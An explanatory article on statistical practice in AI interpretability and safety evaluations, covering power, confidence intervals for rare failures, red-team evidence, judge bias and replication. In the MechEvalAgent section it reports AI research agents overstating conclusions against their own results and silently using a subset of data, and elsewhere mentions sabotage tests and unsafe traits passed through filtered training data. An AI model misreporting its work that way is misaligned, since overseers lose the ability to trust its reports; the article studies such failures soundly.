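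Dadfar also found that steering Llama along a direction linked to self-examination made it use more introspective words (d = 0.59 in 200 runs). This result doesn't show whether those words describe the activations accurately.

#### Ratings before and after the question

When Martorell and Bianchi steered a model along the direction for a state, its rating of that state moved as expected in 25 of the 32 pairs of model and state. Steering one way rather than the other shifted the rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, depending on the state. The ratings therefore depend partly on the model's activations.

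The ratings were nevertheless poor measures of the states before the question. The probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings (a correlation of about 0.14), counting only the 13 pairs with a significant positive relation. After the question, it explained an average of 13.6% across 19 pairs (a correlation of about 0.37). Averaging over tokens cannot easily explain the increase, because the earlier reading was averaged over a whole response and the later one came from a single token. When the next turn contained no rating question, a single token at the same position also had almost no relation to the rating.

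Asking the question changed the activations, moving the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response moved them just as far. The ratings were also not very specific to the states they described. A rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in 9 of the 32 pairs, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. A more sensitive comparison with shuffled probes found that ratings were slightly more related to the probe for the correct state (p = 0.013).

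These models had at most 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The reading after the question also comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to give. In a study that took only this later reading, the relation would have explained almost seven times as much variance as the relation with the state the study was meant to measure.

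## Statistics in safety evaluations

With enough activations, an interpretability team can make almost any correlation significant. Safety evaluations often have the opposite problem, because the behaviour is rare and there are few independent scenarios. A test of whether an agent sabotages its user's code, for instance, may have thousands of runs but only a dozen scenarios, and most runs may contain no sabotage. A real and important difference between two models can then easily fail to reach significance.

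Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much less precise a score becomes when test problems come from few scenarios, using GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that turns each question template into many variants. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation between draws of 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten. The 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with ten.

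Resampling whole templates raised the share of intervals containing the true score from 51% to only 85%, because ten templates provide little information about how much templates differ. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the same method failed every time if all the tasks came from one repository. Qiu instead estimated the correlation within groups from other data, such as earlier models' results, and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect. Between 93% and 98% of the intervals then contained the true score. A team with few scenarios can therefore still report a reliable interval if earlier results exist for a wider set of scenarios.

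### Standard errors, pairing and power

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample of all the questions the evaluators could have asked. If s is the score on one question and s̄ is the average over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is

SE = √(Var(s)/n)

For scores of 0 or 1, the standard error is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), where s̄ is the mean score and n is the number of prompts. If a model gives 12 harmful answers to 400 unrelated prompts, the rate is 3% and the standard error is 0.85 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from 1.3% to 4.7%.

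When questions come in groups, the standard error needs another term:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j from the same group. If a model tends to get all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both the clustered and the simple standard error for Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the simple one was 0.44.

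To compare two models that answered different questions, researchers can use √(SE_A² + SE_B²) as the standard error of the difference. If both models answered the same questions, a paired analysis is usually more precise:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

In an example Miller invented, one model gets 65.5% of 5,000 mathematics questions right and another gets 63.0%. Without pairing the scores by question, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. With pairing, and a correlation of r = 0.5 between the two models' scores, it runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Pairing narrows the interval without requiring more data because it cancels out the difficulty of questions that are hard for both models.

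Miller also gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

For a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85. ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. Each σ² is the variance between one model's answers to the same question, and K is the number of times the model answers it, so increasing K shrinks only the σ² terms.

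Miller's worked example gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a difference of 3 points between two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. The paper mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω². With that correlation, ω² is 1/12, and the answer is 727.

For independent pass-or-fail trials of two models, the formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 50% to 52%, the variances add up to 0.4996. Dividing by 0.02² gives 1,249, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 9,800 trials per model. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the variances add up to 0.0295, and the same calculation gives about 2,300 trials per model.

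| Change in the rate | Trials per model for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

A rise of one percentage point is much easier to detect near 1% than near 50%, because a measured rate varies less by chance when it is near zero. But each time the behaviour becomes ten times rarer, detecting a doubling of its rate takes about ten times as many trials. If the trials come in groups, the required number of trials must also be multiplied by the design effect.

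Pairing helps with rare behaviour only if the two models fail on the same prompts. If the second model fails on every prompt where the first one does, plus an equal number of others, about 780 shared prompts are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. If the two models fail on unrelated prompts, pairing barely reduces the number of prompts needed.

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise in an evaluation, because this changes the behaviour under test. Lowering it is a particularly bad idea when the behaviour is rare. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so a harmful answer that normally appears 1% of the time may never appear.

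### When a test finds no failures

If a model fails at rate p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate when no failures are seen. For small p, this bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 at the 95% level would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

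The rule assumes independent trials. If the 300 prompts came from 30 templates, and prompts from the same template always passed or failed together, the test would amount to only 30 independent trials. The limit would then be about 10% instead of 1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far red-team results should shift someone's beliefs by comparing a model that fails at a given rate with one that fails half as often. The next table shows the results as odds for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests.

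| Rates compared | Evidence from no failures | Evidence from one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 7 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

In the first row, even one failure favours the safer model, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times. In the last row, a clean result provides almost no evidence. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size can provide good evidence about common failures but not about very rare ones. If the rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials would shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

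A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Suppose a skilled attacker would succeed in 90% of attempts against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. One failed attempt then favours "safe" by 9 to 1. If the unsafe model misbehaved on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. A failed attempt would provide no evidence if the attacker would succeed 90% of the time against both models, so judging a test also requires knowing the success rate against safe models.

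### Intervals for small benchmarks

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests how well this works for small benchmarks. They simulated models with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, tested them on datasets of 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

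The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the problem is much worse for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time, 37% of tests with 100 trials find no misbehaviour. The standard interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly suggests certainty. Only 63% of the supposed 95% intervals contain the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) of p. It uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate, so it does not shrink to zero width when there are no failures. The Bayesian interval assumes at first that all rates are equally plausible. After S failures in n trials, it is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S.

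| Result | Standard 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |
| 12 of 400 | 1.3% to 4.7% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% |

The Bayesian limits are within about 0.3 percentage points of the Wilson limits in every row. The last upper limit is above the 1% from the rule of three because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side. Wilson intervals are still approximate: with a true rate of 1% and 100 trials, about 92% of them contain the true rate.

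Miller assumes a large number of questions, so the two papers conflict less than one would expect from their titles. But in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small, grouped datasets, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

#### Hierarchical models

*HiBayES*, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), extends this approach to data with several levels, such as repeated runs within tasks, tasks within domains, and several AI models attempting the same tasks. It fits Bayesian multilevel (hierarchical) models, which use data from other tasks to help estimate results for a task with few runs.

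Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of 10 runs of one scenario, and in an average of 5% of runs in other scenarios. If the scenarios are similar enough for that average to count as 20 extra runs, 1 of them with misbehavior, the combined estimate for this scenario is (1 + 3)/(20 + 10), or about 13%. If the scenarios differed more, the average would count for less and the estimate would be closer to the 30% observed in this scenario.

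UK AISI tried the package on three problems. In a comparison of two models, the package found differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests but described the uncertainty in more detail. Its advantage was clearer where benchmarks had very different numbers of questions, and on tasks that models either always or never solved. Small samples are hard to avoid in such work because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. But with only two or three scenarios, a hierarchical model's estimate of how much scenarios differ depends heavily on the prior.

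#### Errors by the judge

None of these intervals accounts for scoring mistakes. Many safety evaluations use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement between judge and humans, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". If a judge wrongly flags slightly more of one model's answers, for example because they are longer, a large sample will make that bias statistically significant.

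Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias. Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 answers. People check a random 500 of them and find that the judge's rate is one percentage point too high, so the corrected rate is 3% − 1% = 2%. If the judge's only mistakes in the subset were five false alarms, the standard error rises from 0.17 percentage points, which ignores the judge's errors, to about 0.48, because the correction is estimated from only 500 answers.

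### How often researchers report uncertainty

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the papers used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. This figure includes papers that only gave error bars, so the share that ran tests may be lower, although people often cite 16% as that share. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Practice may also have improved since 2024.

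AI companies now publish more error bars, but often don't explain them. In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo found that most bars showed one standard error on each side, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time, and that some had no clear label. METR, which evaluates AI models, was the only organisation he found using 95% intervals. When readers compare two independent results by eye and see equally long bars that just touch, the p-value for the difference is 0.16 if the bars show one standard error, but about 0.006 if they show 95% intervals.

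*ShallowDefend* (2026) makes a safety comparison that its data clearly support. It tests methods for making models resist harmful requests over several turns of conversation. It measures the share of safe responses in five sets of 500 to 1,400 dialogues and gives a 95% Wilson interval for each rate. On the model Qwen3-8B, the average safe rate for one version of its method exceeded that of the strongest rival by nearly nine times the interval's half-width, and the two methods' intervals did not overlap on any of the five sets.

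The paper acknowledges that its other comparisons are less certain. If about 90% of responses are safe, 500 independent dialogues per method give 80% power only for differences of about 5 points or more. The intervals for single sets treat the dialogues as independent, while the interval for the overall average is calculated by resampling whole groups of dialogues about the same harmful behaviour. None of the intervals accounts for variation between training runs.

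### The GSM-Symbolic dispute

In 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic to test whether language models can reason. To build it, they took 100 questions from GSM8K, an established set of school mathematics problems, and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals. The researchers took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning and relied on patterns from their training data.

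Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights. The evaluation has 5,000 variants but only 100 originals, and each original shares a template with 50 variants. They therefore used a mixed model, a kind of multilevel model, in which each template has its own difficulty:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × V + u

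Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and u is how easy the template is. The odds ratio e^b is the odds of a correct answer on a variant divided by the odds on an original, so a value below 1 means the model does worse on variants. The intervals come from resampling whole templates 2,000 times.

| Model | Originals correct | Variants correct | Change in points | 95% interval for the odds ratio | p-value |
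|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | −20.3 | 0.13 to 0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | −7.6 | 0.11 to 0.79 | 0.013 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | −7.9 | 0.17 to 0.92 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | −8.5 | 0.28 to 0.91 | 0.025 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | −7.6 | 0.25 to 0.91 | 0.026 |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | −7.0 | 0.22 to 0.91 | 0.030 |
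| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82% | 75.1% | −6.9 | 0.19 to 0.96 | 0.042 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | −8.2 | 0.25 to 0.97 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 52% | 45.3% | −6.7 | 0.34 to 1.04 | 0.072 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 69.9% | −7.1 | 0.21 to 1.07 | 0.078 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 38% | 33.0% | −5.0 | 0.37 to 1.18 | 0.19 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 86% | 82.6% | −3.4 | 0.18 to 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k-instruct | 91% | 88.2% | −2.8 | 0.13 to 1.56 | 0.30 |
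| gemma-2-2b | 24% | 20.9% | −3.1 | 0.39 to 1.41 | 0.32 |
| gemma-2-27b-it | 90% | 87.6% | −2.4 | 0.14 to 1.81 | 0.38 |
| gemma-2b-it | 10% | 7.5% | −2.5 | 0.26 to 2.10 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 33% | 35.5% | +2.5 | 0.64 to 2.43 | 0.51 |
| Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct | 80% | 78.7% | −1.3 | 0.38 to 1.76 | 0.71 |
| gemma-7b | 48% | 47.7% | −0.3 | 0.53 to 1.71 | 0.95 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 42% | 41.8% | −0.2 | 0.52 to 1.86 | 0.99 |

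The odds of a correct answer changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, but only phi-2's change remained significant after a Holm correction. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the effect is much less common than the original study implied. This conclusion is too strong, because the interval for nine of the 12 models without a significant change still includes a halving of the odds. With only 100 originals, the test could easily have missed real drops in these models.

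Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. The 19 drops are not independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions, which may happen to be easier than their variants. A single analysis that resamples the templates for all 20 models together would test for a general drop more directly than 20 separate tests.

The reanalysis also gives a stronger reason to question what the drop means. The variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although the original study had reported no significant increase in their range. When the researchers added number size to the mixed model, four of the eight significant effects lost significance. This alone is weak evidence, since an effect can cross the 0.05 threshold without changing much. The results for phi-2 are more convincing. With the original prompt, it scored 20 points lower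 on the variants than on the originals, but it scored 4 points higher on the variants when asked to write a short program that did the arithmetic. Its problem may therefore be calculation more than reasoning.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model on 500 unrelated prompts each. The old model gives 3 harmful answers and the new one gives 6. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.5, and the developer reports no significant difference in safety. But a 95% confidence interval for the change in the harmful-answer rate, based on Wilson's method, runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 2.0. The new model could be several times as likely as the old one to give a harmful answer. If its true rate were double the old model's, 1.2% instead of 0.6%, a test of this size would have less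 than a 20% chance of detecting the difference.

To support a safety claim, the developer should instead use a non-inferiority test, a one-sided version of the equivalence test, with the largest acceptable increase as its bound. With a bound of one percentage point, the result above fails the test. If both models had a true rate of 1%, the developer would need about 1,200 independent trials per model for an 80% chance of passing, or 2,100 for a 95% chance.

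Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026) recommend equivalence tests for non-significant results in studies of whether AI helps people do harm. They argue that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so these studies should have at least 95% power instead of the usual 80%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would then take about 3,800 trials per model instead of about 2,300. They also recommend reporting both raw and corrected p-values, so that a strict correction does not hide a real risk.

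The choice of test also affects whether developers benefit from collecting more data. If a non-significant difference counts as evidence of safety, a developer can make a favourable result more likely by using a smaller sample. In a non-inferiority test, a model fails if the sample is too small, so a developer with a safe model has a reason to collect more data.

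## Whether the findings replicate

A developer can measure a difference between two models precisely by collecting more answers, but the measurement covers only those models, that source of prompts and that scoring method. To learn whether a result holds more widely, researchers repeat the study and change something. The table shows four kinds of replication and how each would apply to the opening result, a correlation of 0.02 between a latent and false answers in 100,000 examples.

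| Kind of replication | What changes | What happens to the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Nothing, except perhaps the computer | It is 0.02 again, even if it arose by chance |
| Repeating the analysis on new data | The questions and the model's answers | It is significant again almost every time, if it is real in this model |
| Retraining with new seeds | The random starting weights and often the order of the training data | It may vanish or change sign, because it may exist only in the original network |
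| Moving to another model | The architecture, size or training data | Researchers first have to decide which latent in the new model to test |

Rerunning the code can reveal bugs, missing files and numbers that don't match the paper. It cannot distinguish a real effect from chance, because any chance pattern in the data will appear again. A rerun also repeats every choice the analyst made, so it would not have revealed the disagreements between circuits that Mahale found by changing the settings.

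New data can help show whether a finding was luck. If a team tested 10,000 unrelated latents on 1,000 examples and picked the strongest, that latent would have a correlation of about 0.12 in the original data but would average zero in new samples. But a tiny real effect can replicate reliably. If the true correlation is 0.02, more than 99.99% of new samples of 100,000 examples will give a significant result in the same direction.

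### New seeds and new models

An effect that is real in one network can be absent from another. Suppose a team retrains its model many times, finds the latent in each network that best matches the original, and measures that latent's correlation with false answers. If the true correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the team uses 100,000 examples per network, about 76% of the networks would show a significant correlation, half of them positive and half negative. The original finding would therefore replicate almost every time on new questions in the original network, but it would replicate with the same sign in only about 38% of retrained networks.

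Retraining is expensive, so most teams train only a few seeds, which is enough to detect large effects. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out interpretability research. In one experiment, the system fine-tuned models on laboratory advice from a teacher model with unsafe habits, after a filter removed any advice it judged unsafe. The resulting models still gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for models that learned from a normal teacher.

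Each condition had three training runs. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 percentage points, the interval would extend 5 points each way, far less than the gap of 30. But detecting a gap of 1 point with 80% power would require about 63 training runs per condition, no matter how many questions each model answered.

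The claim determines what counts as the same finding in another model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) searched 36 networks for attention heads that focus on the token just before the current one. The networks were nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. Such heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their location varied. In the smallest model, for example, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A claim about when these heads develop would therefore generalise much better than one about which layer they are in.

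The strength of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the attention starts low and rises in every network, and any two curves with that shape correlate strongly. Larger models also reached higher peaks, perhaps partly because Trott used the strongest head in each network and larger models have more heads to choose from. All the networks had the same training data. The study measured a pattern of attention but did not test whether the models rely on it, or how reliable published papers are.

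### Why small studies exaggerate

A real effect often looks weaker when researchers repeat a study on new data. One reason is that researchers publish significant results more readily than nonsignificant ones, and in a small sample only an overestimate can be significant. Gelman calls this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error, and a significant result with the wrong sign a type S (sign) error.

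Suppose many teams study a true correlation of 0.02, and each publishes only if p ≤ 0.05. The next table shows what they would publish, calculated from the bell curve.

| Examples per team | Chance of a significant result | Average strength of the published correlations | Exaggeration | Published results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5% | 0.23 | 12 times | 28% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.076 | 3.8 times | 5% |
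| 10,000 | 52% | 0.028 | 1.4 times | below 0.01% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.020 | none | practically none |

If the true correlation is 0.02 and teams publish only significant results, every published correlation from a sample of 1,000 examples will be at least three times too strong, because a correlation must be stronger than 0.062 to be significant at that sample size. If the teams published every result, the published correlations would average 0.02 at every sample size.

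A weak effect can reach significance in a small, noisy sample if its size is overestimated, as the table shows. This can mislead people who plan replications. A second team that took the average published correlation of 0.076 at face value would calculate that it needed about 1,350 examples for 80% power, but its real chance of a significant result in the right direction would be about 11%. If the replication failed, people might wrongly conclude that the effect did not exist.

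In interpretability, exaggeration is most likely in experiments with few prompts, as is common with ablations.

### Why trivial effects replicate

With 100,000 examples, exaggerated effect sizes are no longer a problem, but almost any effect will replicate, even a trivial one. If a latent correlates with false answers only because both depend on how rare the words are, the correlation will reappear in new questions from the same source. The replication would then confirm the correlation but not the team's explanation of it.

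A bias can also replicate if the original study and its repeats share it. If an AI judge wrongly flags 3.2% of one model's answers and 2.8% of those from an equally safe model, the difference would be significant in more than 99.9% of repeats with 100,000 answers from each. A replication could reveal the mistake only if it used a different judge or checked the judge's decisions against human labels. Similarly, repeating the original comparison could not have settled the dispute over whether vision and language models are converging, because the dispute was about what score to expect by chance.

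### Replication rates in psychology

Psychologists have much better data on replication than AI researchers do. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four large projects that repeated published studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences with new participants. The projects usually tested one key finding per paper. Three of them counted a finding as replicated if the new result was significant at 0.05 and in the original direction. The fourth combined data from many laboratories and required p < 0.0001.

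Overall, 49% of the findings replicated. The rate was about 74% for findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less and 28% for the rest. Roughly half of the findings were in each group, so each rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

We would expect such a gap if some of the original findings were false positives. When there is no effect, 90% of significant p-values are above 0.005, compared with 38% when there is an effect and the study has 80% power to detect it. A p-value just below 0.05 is therefore a warning sign, but we can't tell from it whether the problem was a small sample, a flexible analysis or bad luck.

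Researchers also bet on the results in prediction markets before the replications, and the markets predicted the outcome correctly about 73% of the time. Based on the figures above, predicting success whenever the original p-value was 0.005 or less would have been about as accurate.

Some of the failed replications may have missed real effects. Two of the projects had about 90% power to detect an effect of the original size, but they had less power to detect the true effect if the original study had exaggerated it. A later project allowed for this by aiming for 90% power to detect an effect three-quarters of the original size. If the first round of data didn't show the effect, the researchers collected more until they had 90% power to detect an effect half the original size.

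*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a larger study, found a similar overall rate. Replications of 274 claims from 164 papers produced a significant result in the original pattern for 55% of the claims. The rate depended heavily on the definition of success, ranging from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions.

Psychologists also report stronger p-values than they used to, according to *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, which covers 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024. But weak p-values don't always indicate careless work. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities tended to publish the weakest ones, largely because they studied subtle effects that took a lot of labor and money to measure.

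The 74% figure does not apply to interpretability, where a team can reach p ≤ 0.005 for a trivial correlation by running the model on more text. Such a correlation would probably replicate more than 74% of the time on new prompts from the same source, but replication would be no reason to think it matters or would appear in another model.

### Conflicting explanations in human papers

Published interpretability papers can also conflict without either team's data being wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) discusses two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of how neural networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper, in 2025, brought the two into one framework and showed that both were partly right, but that differences in their methods made their results impossible to compare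 directly.

Rerunning either team's code or using a larger sample would probably not have resolved this conflict, because the teams disagreed about what the results meant. A single case also can't show how often such conflicts occur.

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could attach replications, failed attempts and corrections to a paper at any time. Such work is now scattered across forum posts and private messages, and brings little career credit. The platform would need users, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited any.

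### MechEvalAgent's checks of 30 projects

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that run a project's code and go through a checklist. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Ten were code repositories for papers by human researchers. AI agents produced the other 20, of which ten tried to reproduce known results and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

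MechEvalAgent evaluated every project three times, and an item counted as a failure if it failed in any run. The table gives the failure rates across all 30 projects.

| Check | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| At least one problem with reproducibility | over 90% of projects |
| At least one problem with coherence (whether plan, code, results and conclusions fit together) | 80% of projects |
| Quality of the code, averaged over four checks | 60% |
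| Main results include error bars or a significance test | 80% |
| Code carries out the whole plan | 23.3% |
| Choices and conclusions have a justification | 23.3% |
| Effects are clearly larger than trivial | 6.7% |

All 20 AI projects failed the check for error bars or significance tests, compared with four of the ten human projects. The gap was much smaller across the whole checklist, where the human projects passed 78.9% of checks and the two groups of AI projects passed 75.0% and 75.7%.

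The 60% failure rate for code includes problems that do not make a result wrong, such as repetitive code. Human experts agreed with MechEvalAgent about repetition for only 30% to 40% of projects. AI agents often hit an error early and fixed it in the next block of code. In the human repositories, MechEvalAgent found a notebook that would not open and missing code for two analyses reported in a paper. These problems prevent other people from checking the results, but they are not evidence that the results are false.

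Human experts who used the same checklist agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of items. The experts identified 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others that the experts had not identified. The experts had co-written the MechEvalAgent paper, and only one of them reviewed each project, so it is hard to tell how many of the 51 another expert would have accepted.

The test of whether findings generalise was lenient. A finding passed if it held for at least one example in a new model and one new piece of data, and the evaluating agent had up to three attempts to find suitable ones. A tiny effect could easily pass this test by chance.

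#### A conclusion without a working circuit

An AI agent failed to reproduce the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, which human researchers had described in an earlier paper. The agent measured how strongly the model favored the correct name over the wrong one, first with the full model and then with only its proposed circuit. A faithful circuit would reproduce close to 100% of the full model's preference. The agent's circuit scored −4.2%, meaning that it slightly favored the wrong name on average. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis.

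Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result from its training data. The case is evidence against the agent's report rather than the original paper. It also seems to have been unusual. The average failure rate of 27.3% across the five consistency checks implies that only one of the 30 projects failed the check for conclusions that contradict the recorded results.

Another AI agent claimed to have found a circuit that recognises unanswerable questions. Disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was especially important.

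#### How close a repeated result should be

In a third project, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, which counted as a failure because the checklist allowed a difference of only 5%. The project's agent had used only the first 20 examples without disclosing it, while MechEvalAgent used the full dataset.

Leaving out most of the data without saying so is a fault, but the difference between the two numbers is not surprising. If 0.66 is a correlation across 20 independent examples, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.31 to 0.85.

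A 5% limit on the difference between two results makes sense for rerunning code on the same data. On new data, it would reject most real but tiny effects. If a true correlation is 0.02, estimates from two independent samples of 100,000 examples will typically differ by about 0.0045, or 22% of the true value. They would differ by more than 0.001, which is 5% of the true value, about 82% of the time, even though both would almost certainly be significant. Comparing the difference with its standard error is a better test.

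### AI agents that test published claims

AI agents can now run many interpretability experiments with little help. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the MechEvalAgent project, the speaker said the new bottleneck is reviewing and trusting the agents' work.

Wang and colleagues gave an AI system, Mechanist, claims from 16 recent interpretability papers on nine topics. It had no access to the papers or their code, so it had to design its own experiments. A claim that holds up under this demanding kind of replication is less likely to depend on the original team's choices. Two other AI systems, Claude Code and AI Scientist, received the same claims. Three human experts then scored the work.

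| What the experts assessed | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiments | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

Mechanist scored about 9 to 13 percentage points higher than Claude Code and 31 to 38 points higher than AI Scientist. AI judges also ranked it first, although by smaller margins.

These scores rate the quality of the AI agents' experiments and are not replication rates for the 16 papers. An agent could score well after failing to confirm a claim if it gave a plausible reason for the difference. Agreement with a paper is also weaker evidence when the agent has the expected answer in advance, as the case of the −4.2% circuit shows.

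A failed replication can be just as hard to interpret. One experiment called for finding steering directions with Recursive Feature Machines. Mechanist did this, but Claude Code substituted a simpler method and did not systematically tune the steering strength. If Claude Code's version had found no effect, the original claim could still have been correct.

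## When an effect should change a decision

Evidence matters to a decision if it could change which available action has the lowest expected loss, meaning the average loss across everything that might be true, weighted by probability. Expected loss depends on the size of the effect, how often it will occur and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A result can therefore be significant and replicate on new data without changing what anyone should do.

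### Comparing expected losses

Suppose a developer suspects that a new model fails more often than the old one. It can release the model now or delay the release to fix the problem. Let P be the probability that the failure rate rose, δ the size of the rise, N the number of times people will use the model, h the harm from each failure and C the cost of the delay. If the fix would work completely, the developer should delay when

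P × δ × N × h > C

The left side is the expected harm from releasing now. Dividing both sides by δ × N × h gives the lowest probability that justifies a delay, C/(δ × N × h). If the size of the rise is also uncertain, P × δ becomes the probability-weighted average of the possible rises. A non-significant result can therefore justify a delay if that average is large enough, and significance alone does not justify one.

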